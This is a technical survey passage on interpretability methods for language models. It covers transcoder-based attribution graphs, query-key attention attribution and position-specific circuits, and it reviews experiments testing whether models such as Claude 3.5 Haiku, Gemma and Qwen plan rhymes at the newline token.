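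### Replacing the MLPs with features

The MLP layers are the main obstacle to drawing such a graph. Because an MLP is nonlinear, there is no fixed number for how strongly a feature before it drives a feature after it. A transcoder gets around this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, using sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For feature *i*, which reads at layer $\ell_i$,

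$$f_i(t) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(w_i \cdot x_t^{\ell_i}), \qquad \hat y_t^{\,\ell} = \sum_{i:\,\ell_i \le \ell} f_i(t)\, d_i^{\,\ell}$$

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The feature writes the direction $d_i^{\,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y_t^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output there. Training reduces both the prediction error across all layers and a sparsity penalty. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

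Graphs are shorter when features can write to several layers. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the researchers point out that it describes a different mechanism if the original model really does strengthen "Copenhagen" layer by layer.

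### Computing the edges

Small errors add up when transcoders replace every MLP in a model. In an 18-layer test model, the version with transcoders gave the same most likely next token as the original for only half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that the model got wrong or that were very easy to predict. To study a single prompt, researchers therefore build what Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoders' prediction. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Every activation then matches the original exactly, but only for this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the direct effects between features are exact in this model but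 leave out any influence on the attention weights.

The graph gets a node for every active feature at every position, every input token, every error term and each likely next token. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

$$A(s \to t) = f_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\, w_t$$

where $f_s$ is the source's activation, $w_t$ is the direction the target reads, and $J_\ell$ describes how a vector written at the source's position and layer $\ell$ reaches the target. If both features are at the same position, the vector can simply stay in the residual stream. To reach another position, it has to pass through at least one attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and by a learned matrix. $J_\ell$ adds up all these routes.

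Suppose the source's activation is 2, and the only route from it to the target is through a head with an attention weight of 0.6. The head turns the source's direction into a vector whose dot product with $w_t$ is 0.5. The edge is then 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold, so if the target's other edges sum to 0.5, that value is 1.1. With a threshold of 1, the feature is active. If the attention weight had been only 0.1, the total would have been 0.6 and the feature would have stayed at zero.

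One backward pass per target gives all its incoming edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so the next step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If *N* is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other over paths of any length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

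If half of the input to the word "Austin" comes from one feature, and 40% of that feature's input comes from another, this path adds 0.2 to the second feature's influence on "Austin". The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that works against an answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

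A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the features and group similar nodes by hand. Because the diagrams in their papers show these groups, the diagrams depend on human judgement as well as on the calculation.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and a group of features for the word "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas step.

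The model predicts the next word from the vector at "is", but "Dallas" is one word earlier and "capital" is six words earlier, so both paths must pass through attention. The graph shows this movement between positions as edges between columns. A list of important features or words would not include these edges.

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. They inhibited groups of features by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model did not continue with a capital. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model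 answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because replacing the state features would not be expected to change the answer if the model had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

Some interventions give less clear results. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which looks like the last digit of 9 + 9 with the approximate size unchanged. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

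In broader tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The researchers also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a direct edge is more trustworthy than a long path.

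### Why the model attended there

In the invented example above, the target feature was active because a head attended to the source with a weight of 0.6. The graph includes this weight but not what produced it. Ameisen and colleagues also held attention fixed in their interventions, so those tests could not reveal what produced the weight either.

This matters little for some prompts and a lot for others. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. That edge explains almost nothing, because the interesting part is how the model picked out that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

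Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with query-key attribution. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position by combining the vector at the current position *q*, the query side, with the vector at the earlier position *k*, the key side. The score is linear in each vector separately. If a sparse autoencoder has split both vectors into features, the score splits into pairs:

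$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(q)\, f_j(k)\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

$W_{QK}$ is a learned matrix that belongs to the head. A softmax then turns the scores for all positions into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose that an "aunt" feature has activation 2 at the second "Aunt". A feature for names of aunts and uncles has activation 1.5 at "Sally", and a feature for first names has activation 1 there. If the matrix gives the "aunt" feature's pairings with these two features strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, they contribute 2.4 and 0.6 to the score, for a total of 3.0. Another name, "Tom", has only the first-name feature and gets 0.6. If these are the only two candidates, "Sally" receives 92% of the attention. Without the feature for names of aunts and uncles, each name would receive 50%.

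This resembles what Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku. The heads that carried "Sally" forward responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Scaling down the aunt-and-uncle features on the key side, in about 3% to 10% of the heads, made the model produce generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers had to steer that many heads partly because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough.

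They also had to work out which heads carry a given edge. In the original graphs, an edge can run through several layers, and each layer offers a choice of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, there are about 371,000 possible sequences over five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge covers only one. Head *h* then contributes

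$$L_h = f_s f_t\, (d_t^\top O_h V_h\, d_s)\, \alpha_h$$

to the edge, where $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions and $O_h V_h$ is the matrix it applies to what it copies. The price is that edges now pass through the real, nonlinear MLPs, so they are approximations that may hold only for the prompt at hand.

In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to "correct answer" features at the option with 1945. Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features at that option and activated them at a wrong one, which changed the model's answer. They could not trace how the features arose, because error terms obscured the inputs that came from other positions.

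Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the verdict receive strong input from rather similar features at the word "banana". But one set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A list of features and positions would not show the difference between these cases, because it does not record which head carried the information.

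Query-key attribution explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. If "Tom" also had a score of 3.0, "Sally" would get only half of the attention, even though its own score had not changed. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores at all positions, but they have no automatic way to identify which of the other positions are important.

### Turning attention into nodes

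He, Wang and colleagues (2026), of the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, also replace the attention layers. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, they train a substitute with thousands of small heads, few of which are active at once. Each head's output lies along a single direction, as a dictionary feature's does. The method is meant to separate behaviours that several ordinary heads carry out together, a problem similar to superposition in neurons. In automated tests, the small heads were about as interpretable as the features of sparse autoencoders.

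OpenMOSS combines these heads with transcoders and calls the result a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Attention has its own nodes in these graphs, and selecting one lists the query and key features that made it attend from one position to another. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows the Dallas prompt in this form. A path between two words includes a node for the move between positions, which the original graphs include only as part of an edge.

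Every replaced layer can add error. Kamath and colleagues tried two ways of adding attention features to transcoder graphs, one of which replaced the attention layers. In both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions, so they chose sparse autoencoders instead.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, build graphs without a replacement model. Their nodes are whole components, such as attention heads, at particular token positions. Each edge is a signal, which is the part of a component's output along a direction that a later head is sensitive to. The method ranks signals by their contribution to an attention weight and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. It uses the actual softmax, so it accounts for competing positions. On a task that requires choosing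 the right name, graphs of Gemma-2 2B averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. Short descriptions worked better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, so most edges in Gemma still lack a usable label.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) also work without a dictionary, by comparing keys that match a query in one respect with keys that don't. In texts that list which object is in which box, they found separate directions for an object's identity and its place in the list. When they swapped both between two boxes, most of the attention moved to the wrong box. The method finds only properties that researchers already thought to compare, and it left part of each attention score unexplained.

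Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes how to make a trained model's attention sparse through further training. Accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2.

### Circuits that differ by position

An attribution graph describes one prompt. To find the mechanism behind a whole task, researchers combine results from hundreds of prompts, and this is where they often drop the positions. Two invented connections between model components show how cancellation can then mislead them:

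| | Position 2 | Position 5 | Position 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection A | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Connection B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

Connection A has by far the largest effects, but a method that ranks connections by their sums would keep B and discard A.

Haklay and colleagues, who measured this problem in GPT-2 small, also developed a method that scores each connection separately at each position. It compares a prompt with an altered version, for example "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with one in which the starting year is 1701. The output *m* measures how strongly the model prefers valid end years. For a head *h* at position *t*, the researchers take a single vector from the altered run, recompute the head's output $z_h$ and estimate the effect as

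$$\Delta m \approx (z_h^{*} - z_h) \cdot \nabla_{z_h} m$$

where $z_h^{*}$ is the recomputed output. The replaced vector can be the content that the head copies from an earlier position, the key at that position or the query at *t*. Replacing a key or a query changes the attention weights, so these scores include the effect that frozen graphs leave out. On the other hand, the nodes are whole heads and MLP layers, which have no labels of the kind that features have.

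The labelled stretches of text that let Haklay and colleagues add up scores across prompts form a schema, a list of named spans that every prompt contains in the same order. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both belong to the span "subject", even though they may differ in length. The score of a connection between two spans is the sum over all pairs of tokens in them, averaged over prompts:

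$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in e(x)} g_x(e')$$

*D* is the set of prompts, and $e(x)$ is the set of token-level connections between the two spans in prompt *x*. Scores can still cancel within a span, so some of the original problem remains when a schema has long spans.

A language model can write the schemas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three drafts from different samples of prompts, merged them and assigned every token to a span. It did better when it also received a list of the tokens that most influenced the model under study. In the task with years, for example, it treated the starting year as one span without the list, but with it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human designers had done.

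Haklay and colleagues tested each circuit by switching off every connection outside it and checking whether the model still predicted the same next token. On the task with years, circuits that distinguished positions were as faithful as those that didn't, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on a names task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B. Part of the difference in size follows from how the circuits are defined, because a circuit that doesn't distinguish positions has to include each of its connections at every position. When Claude was given the list of influential tokens, its schemas did about as well as human ones, and slightly better on the names task in Llama-3-8B.

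All of these prompts are a sentence or two long and follow a few patterns. In a reasoning trace, a model may plan, calculate, check and plan again, and in the next trace it may take these steps in a different order. A schema requires the same order throughout, so it cannot align two such traces without further work.

### Error, single prompts and long texts

Error terms are the most immediate limit on attribution graphs. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measure this loss with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input words. On one example prompt, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness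 score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Losses compound along a path, so if each step loses a fifth of its input, two steps keep only 64%.

Unusual text makes this worse. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on those words were error terms, and Lindsey and colleagues could not trace why Haiku refused. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

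Dictionaries are improving. The transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which divides its active features flexibly between layers, scored highest of four designs on both measures. It used 20% fewer active features than the design with the next-best replacement score. The size of transcoders' advantage over the model's own neurons is less clear. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse. But in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), only one of two families of transcoders had a higher replacement score than a sparse selection of neurons when 10 to 100 units were active.

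A graph also omits inactive features, although their inactivity may be the reason for an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact about an unknown person, a researcher has to know that the features for being unable to answer should have been active, and usually finds this out by comparing two prompts.

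Each graph covers a single prompt. A joint review by five research organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares such a graph to a record of one run of a program. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how the model adds numbers in general. Most graphs also explain a single output token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead traces a probe's score, so that a graph can show which features make a concept detectable at some point in the text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each step of written reasoning.

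The graphs quickly become unmanageable as texts get longer. At 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes, and an average-length trace from Bogdan and colleagues' study would have almost a million. Computing every edge would take about one backward pass per node, and the number of possible edges grows with the square of the length. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the work by starting from the output and tracing only the most influential nodes. The joint review lists as an open question whether a few positions would dominate such a graph or the computation would be spread over many.

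Even a complete graph for the last token of a trace would leave out how the model produced its earlier words, because those words appear in the graph only as input, like the user's words. If the model wrote "Texas" in its third sentence and used it in its tenth, the path ends at the word "Texas". To find out why the model wrote it, a researcher needs a second graph with that word as its output.

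## Testing whether a feature acts at one position: planning a rhyme

The best-tested case of a named feature acting at a named position comes from an attribution graph for a poem. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the start of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write this line by improvising, writing most of it freely and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or by planning, choosing "rabbit" before it starts the line and then writing towards it.

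The graph suggested that the model plans the rhyme at a single token, the newline between the two lines. The researchers had expected it to improvise. Other researchers have since looked for the same kind of planning in open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In most of them, changing the activations at the newline has little or no effect on the rhyme.

### Rabbit, habit and green

In the graph for "rabbit", features active on the word "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "it". Those rhyme features activate features on the newline for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features feed into features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit" as the next word.

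Lindsey and colleagues tested the location by steering at one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature that had played the same role in another poem. They then measured how likely the model was to end the line with a different word. Steering changed this probability only at the newline, the only place where the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active.

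The planned word also affects the words before it. In a second graph, for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features support features for comparisons, which promote "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

They also injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

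The 70% measures how often the model follows a plan placed on the newline, not how often it makes one itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their dictionary may lack the right features for the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### Planning forward and planning backward

Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, at least two tokens further on. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If it then writes "is Austin", this is forward planning but not backward planning, because "is" would have come next whatever the capital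 was.

One study tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a task that requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an accountant", and it can choose "an" correctly only if it already represents the noun in some form. All the models did well when the correct article was "a", but only the largest reliably produced "an".

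At the word "is", features for "accountant" were already active. Setting features like these to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that often got the article wrong. Multiplying random active features didn't help. The effect became much weaker when the researchers froze all other features, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. This rules out the explanation that the direction for "accountant" just happens to resemble the direction for "an".

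Planning a whole line was harder. Given 985 first lines of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. In its graphs, unlike in Haiku's, features for an approaching line ending, active near the end of the second line, make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which counts as forward planning.

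They found little backward planning. They removed the last word from lines written under steering and had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about as often as it did when completing the original lines, so the wording of the steered lines had not made that rhyme more likely.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left without steering. In all 23 models they studied, the word the model supplied belonged to the right rhyme family more often than expected by chance. This test may be more sensitive, because the model can't get the rhyme from the first line or from steering. But beating chance is a low standard, and a model that plans only the last few words could meet it.

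### Information that most models leave unused

Finding a representation of the rhyme at the newline does not prove that the model plans the rhyme there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, first for whether rhyme information can be decoded at the newline and then for whether it is causally used.

For the first question, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the vector at the newline, on average about eight tokens before the model writes it. In ordinary web text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, they did far better. In the largest model of each family, the newline was clearly more informative than the first token of the second line. Within Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to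 0.38 in the largest.

For the second question, they used activation patching on pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the vector at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results of replacing the vectors at every layer.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
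|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models that used the newline. Patching the last word works in early layers and stops working around layer 30, just as patching the newline begins to work. Patching the newline has its largest effect at layer 33, where 63% of the lines took the new rhyme. The model therefore seems to move the rhyme from the word to the newline partway through its layers, which would explain why patching works at both positions.

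Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They replaced only the last word's vector, recorded what each head then wrote to the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. Inserting the outputs of all five heads made 57% of the lines take the new rhyme, which is 90% of the rate they got by replacing the whole vector. Using random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing the MLP outputs at the newline.

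These rates come from only five pairs of lines, and at layer 33 they ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. But the rate would not be 63% if the newline had no causal role in the model, and the difference from the other models is large.

Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap outside poetry between the information a probe can decode and the information the model uses. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict which of four animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly all layers. They then replaced that position's vectors at every layer with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

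### A rhyme feature in an open model

Ma and Rui's patching replaces everything at a position, so it supports the location of the plan but doesn't test a named feature. Maar and colleagues came closer to testing the full claim about Haiku. They mostly steered with the difference between the average activations for two rhyme families, adding it at a single token. This worked in every model at the last word of the first line. It had a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, and in Gemma-3-27B.

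A dictionary for Gemma 2 9B contains a feature that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, it is also active on the newline after the first line, when the second line still has to rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not selectively active on the newline, and steering at the newline didn't work well in that model.

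Maar and colleagues then steered at the newline of a poem whose first line ends in "weep". They added the direction of the "night" feature and subtracted that of a feature for words like "deep". The next line ended in the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples. This links a specific feature to a specific position in a model that anyone can examine, but the test used only one poem, and the researchers did not repeat it with random features. The feature also represents a rhyme sound, not a planned word. Trying to steer between the specific words "light" and "night" changed the probabilities by at most 20% in this model and 50% in Gemma-3-27B.

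The last word of the first line can also supply the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers blocked attention from the second line to the newline, to that last word, or to both. The model still planned its rhymes well when either one was blocked, but could not do the task well when both were. The newline can therefore carry the plan without being necessary for it, which is the same overdetermination seen earlier with repeated calculations in reasoning traces.

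### Leverage or decision

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the position sweep on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using cross-layer transcoders that other groups had released. He split the Haiku result into three claims: steering works at only one position, this position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

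His main prompts are four-line poems that stop just before the last word. In one, the third line ends with "She wandered in the dark about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added a feature for "around", repeating this at each token in turn. In Gemma 2 2B, the probability of "around" was about 0.00000005 when he intervened at almost any token, but 0.48 when he intervened at the final token of the prompt.

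He also reanalysed sweeps for 444 combinations of a prompt and an injected feature. In 247 of them, the position with the largest effect had more than ten times the sweep's typical effect, and that position was always the final token. The effect at the newline never exceeded 3.3 times the typical level. So only the first of the three claims holds on these models.

Even that claim is open to an objection, which a reviewer raised and Jacopin made central to his paper. A sweep may find the position from which an intervention has the most leverage on the output, not the position where the model makes its decision. Let *T* be the final position and *p* an earlier one. Suppose that a researcher adds a feature's direction *d* with strength *s*, and that $u_w$ is the direction the output layer uses to score the word *w*. Leaving out the MLPs, the normalisation and longer routes, the score of *w*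 changes by roughly

$$\Delta_T \approx s\,(d \cdot u_w), \qquad \Delta_p \approx s \sum_h \alpha_h\,(u_w^\top O_h V_h\, d)$$

where $\alpha_h$ is head *h*'s attention weight from *T* to *p* and $O_h V_h$ is its copying matrix, as in the formula for graph edges. From the final position, the vector goes straight to the output. From an earlier position, it has to pass through attention.

Suppose the strength is 10 and the direction's match with the word is 0.8. At the final position, the score rises by 8, which multiplies the odds of the word by almost 3,000. From an earlier position, a single head with an attention weight of 0.05 and a match of 0.3 raises the score by 0.15, which multiplies the odds by 1.16. The sweep would show a sharp peak at the final token even if the model had determined the rhyme much earlier. This is more likely with Jacopin's features because he selected ones whose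 directions match the output directions of rhyming words.

To test the objection, he repeated the sweep in three models with ten random features from the same layer. For each feature, he tracked the probability of the word it promotes most.

| Model | Random features with a peak at the final token | Highest probability from a random feature | Probability from the chosen feature |
|---|---|---|---|
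| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 0.0000036 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 of 10 | 0.0029 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6 of 10 | 0.0023 | 0.009 |

The other random features had no peak anywhere. The location of the peak is therefore mostly a property of the final position and is weak evidence about rhyme. But the size of the effect depends on the feature, at least in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen3, the chosen feature was only about four times as effective as the best random one, and Jacopin doesn't count that as evidence of a specific effect.

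A large effect still doesn't show that the model uses the feature at that position. Jacopin found that, without intervention, the features he steered with were inactive at the final token in all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Pushing down an inactive feature removes nothing and only adds the negative of its direction. The sweeps on small models therefore show only what steering along these directions at the final token can do.

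An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), first presented the peak at the final token as a replication of the Haiku finding. It also reported that rhyme features were active there, but its code read the residual stream after the MLP, and the transcoder takes the vector from before the MLP as input. With the right vector, the activations were exactly zero. A revised version corrects both points.

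The objection applies differently to Haiku because the newline comes several words before "rabbit". Steering there has no direct route to that word, so a bias towards the output can't explain the result. However, Maar and colleagues found two heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry much of the rhyme information and attend only to the newline and the word before it. If Haiku has similar heads, almost any direction added at the newline would affect the output more than the same direction added at "carrot". Steering with random features at each position would test this, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report doing so.

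### Giving the model a whole line to write

A model has nothing to plan when the prompt stops just before the rhyme, so Jacopin also cut the poems at the newline after the third line, steered there, and let the models write the whole fourth line. He collected 8,640 lines from four combinations of model and transcoder.

The steering strongly affected the start of the line but not its end. With one Gemma transcoder, the injected word "around" came first in 703 of 720 lines with steering and in none without it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

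Jacopin counted the rhymes in two ways, and neither count shows a convincing effect of steering. In the first, 38 steered lines ended in a word that rhymes with "around", compared with 21 unsteered ones, but lines that began with "around" sometimes ended with it too. The second count, which Jacopin chose after seeing the data, left out lines in which the injected word appeared before the last word. Only 4 steered lines then had the new rhyme, compared with 20 unsteered ones. The experiment could have detected a new rhyme in as few as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the model, far below the 70% in Haiku.

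He could still have steered with the wrong features. To rule that out, he patched the newline in Gemma 2 2B without a transcoder. He took pairs of poems that differ only in the last word of the third line, and replaced the newline's vector at every layer with the one from the other poem. The fourth line rhymed with the other poem's third line in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference well within chance.

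The vectors at the two newlines differed (their cosine similarity went as low as 0.925), so the newline contained information about the word before it, but the model didn't use that information for the rhyme. It could still read the original word directly, which fits the late look back to the first line that Hanna and Ameisen describe in Qwen3.

### A boundary condition

Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition, meaning a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, rather than a refutation. One reason is that he estimates Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than his models. Another is that his transcoders have ten to two thousand times fewer features than the one for Haiku. A search through all the active features at the newline found no concentration of features that promote the coming rhyme, but it covered only one poem per combination and could miss a plan in some other form.

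The methods for finding features also differ. Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" and traced its causes back through a graph, so they could find features that matter several words earlier. Jacopin had no tool for building such graphs with his transcoders, so he searched for features whose directions promote rhyming words. This search favours features that act just before the output. An earlier version of his paper concluded that small models improvise their rhymes, but he now treats this as the simplest explanation, not as a finding.

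The patching experiment makes the wrong-features explanation less likely for Gemma 2 2B. Scale is the obvious remaining explanation, but it can't be the only factor, because the newline matters in Gemma 2 9B but not in Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-70B. Whether a model uses the newline must also depend on how its developers built or trained it.

### Tests for a claim about location

These experiments suggest several tests for any claim that a feature acts at one position, but none of the studies ran all of them on a single model.

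- The model should have several tokens left to write after the position in question. If the prompt ends just before the answer, the final token has an advantage from the start.
- Random features from the same layer, added with the same strength, should not produce the same peak. Researchers should track the word that each random feature itself promotes, because a random feature has no reason to promote the target.
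- The feature should be active at that position without any intervention, and removing it there should change the output. The "rabbit" features in Haiku meet this condition, while the features in Jacopin's sweeps do not.
- Blocking the position should show whether the model needs it. Researchers should also block it together with nearby positions that may hold the same information, as Maar and colleagues did with the newline and the last word.
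- If the claim is about planning, the words in between should change to suit the new ending. The injected word must not be able to count as a success simply by turning up in the text.
- Patching the whole vector from a closely matched prompt should have an effect at the same position. This test needs no dictionary, so it doesn't depend on whether researchers found the right feature.
- The result should hold for several features and strengths, and researchers should report actual probabilities. In one Qwen3-0.6B experiment, a different choice of injected feature turned a 3.5-fold increase into a 33,860-fold one, yet the word's probability was still only 0.9%. The best strength also varied from 1 to 25 between Jacopin's combinations, and Lindsey and colleagues don't give the strength they used.

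## Features defined over steps and longer spans

A model can represent a planned rhyme at a single newline token, but a reasoning step such as checking a result usually takes a sentence or more. Ordinary sparse autoencoders encode each token's vector separately. Their loss sums the reconstruction errors for individual tokens, so training favours features that help reconstruct single vectors. Much of each vector represents the current word and the next one, which helps explain why so many features respond to cue words such as "wait".

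*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loss amounts to assuming that features at different positions are unrelated. The assumption is far from true in the two language models it examines, where the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) finds the same continuity in individual features. After a feature activates, the vectors at later positions still point partly in its direction for a while, even if the feature is no longer active in the dictionary.

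Researchers have responded either by encoding a longer piece of text as one unit or by keeping tokens as the unit and changing the training so that features can last across several tokens.

### What an average keeps

Several of the dictionaries for longer units encode the average of the vectors in a sentence or passage. Suppose a feature for checking is active in two 20-token sentences, with an activation of 20 on a single token in the first and 1 on every token in the second. Its average activation is 1 in both sentences.

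| | Active once | Active throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on each token | 20 on one token, 0 on the other 19 | 1 on all 20 |
| Average over the sentence | 1 | 1 |
| What a token-level dictionary records if its threshold is 2 | 20 on one token | Nothing |
| Average over 200 tokens, if the pattern isn't repeated on the left but continues on the right | 0.1 | 1 |

If the two sentences are otherwise the same on average, the encoder receives the same vector for both and gives the same output. That output cannot show that ablating the feature at one token would remove all of it from the first sentence but only a twentieth of it from the second.

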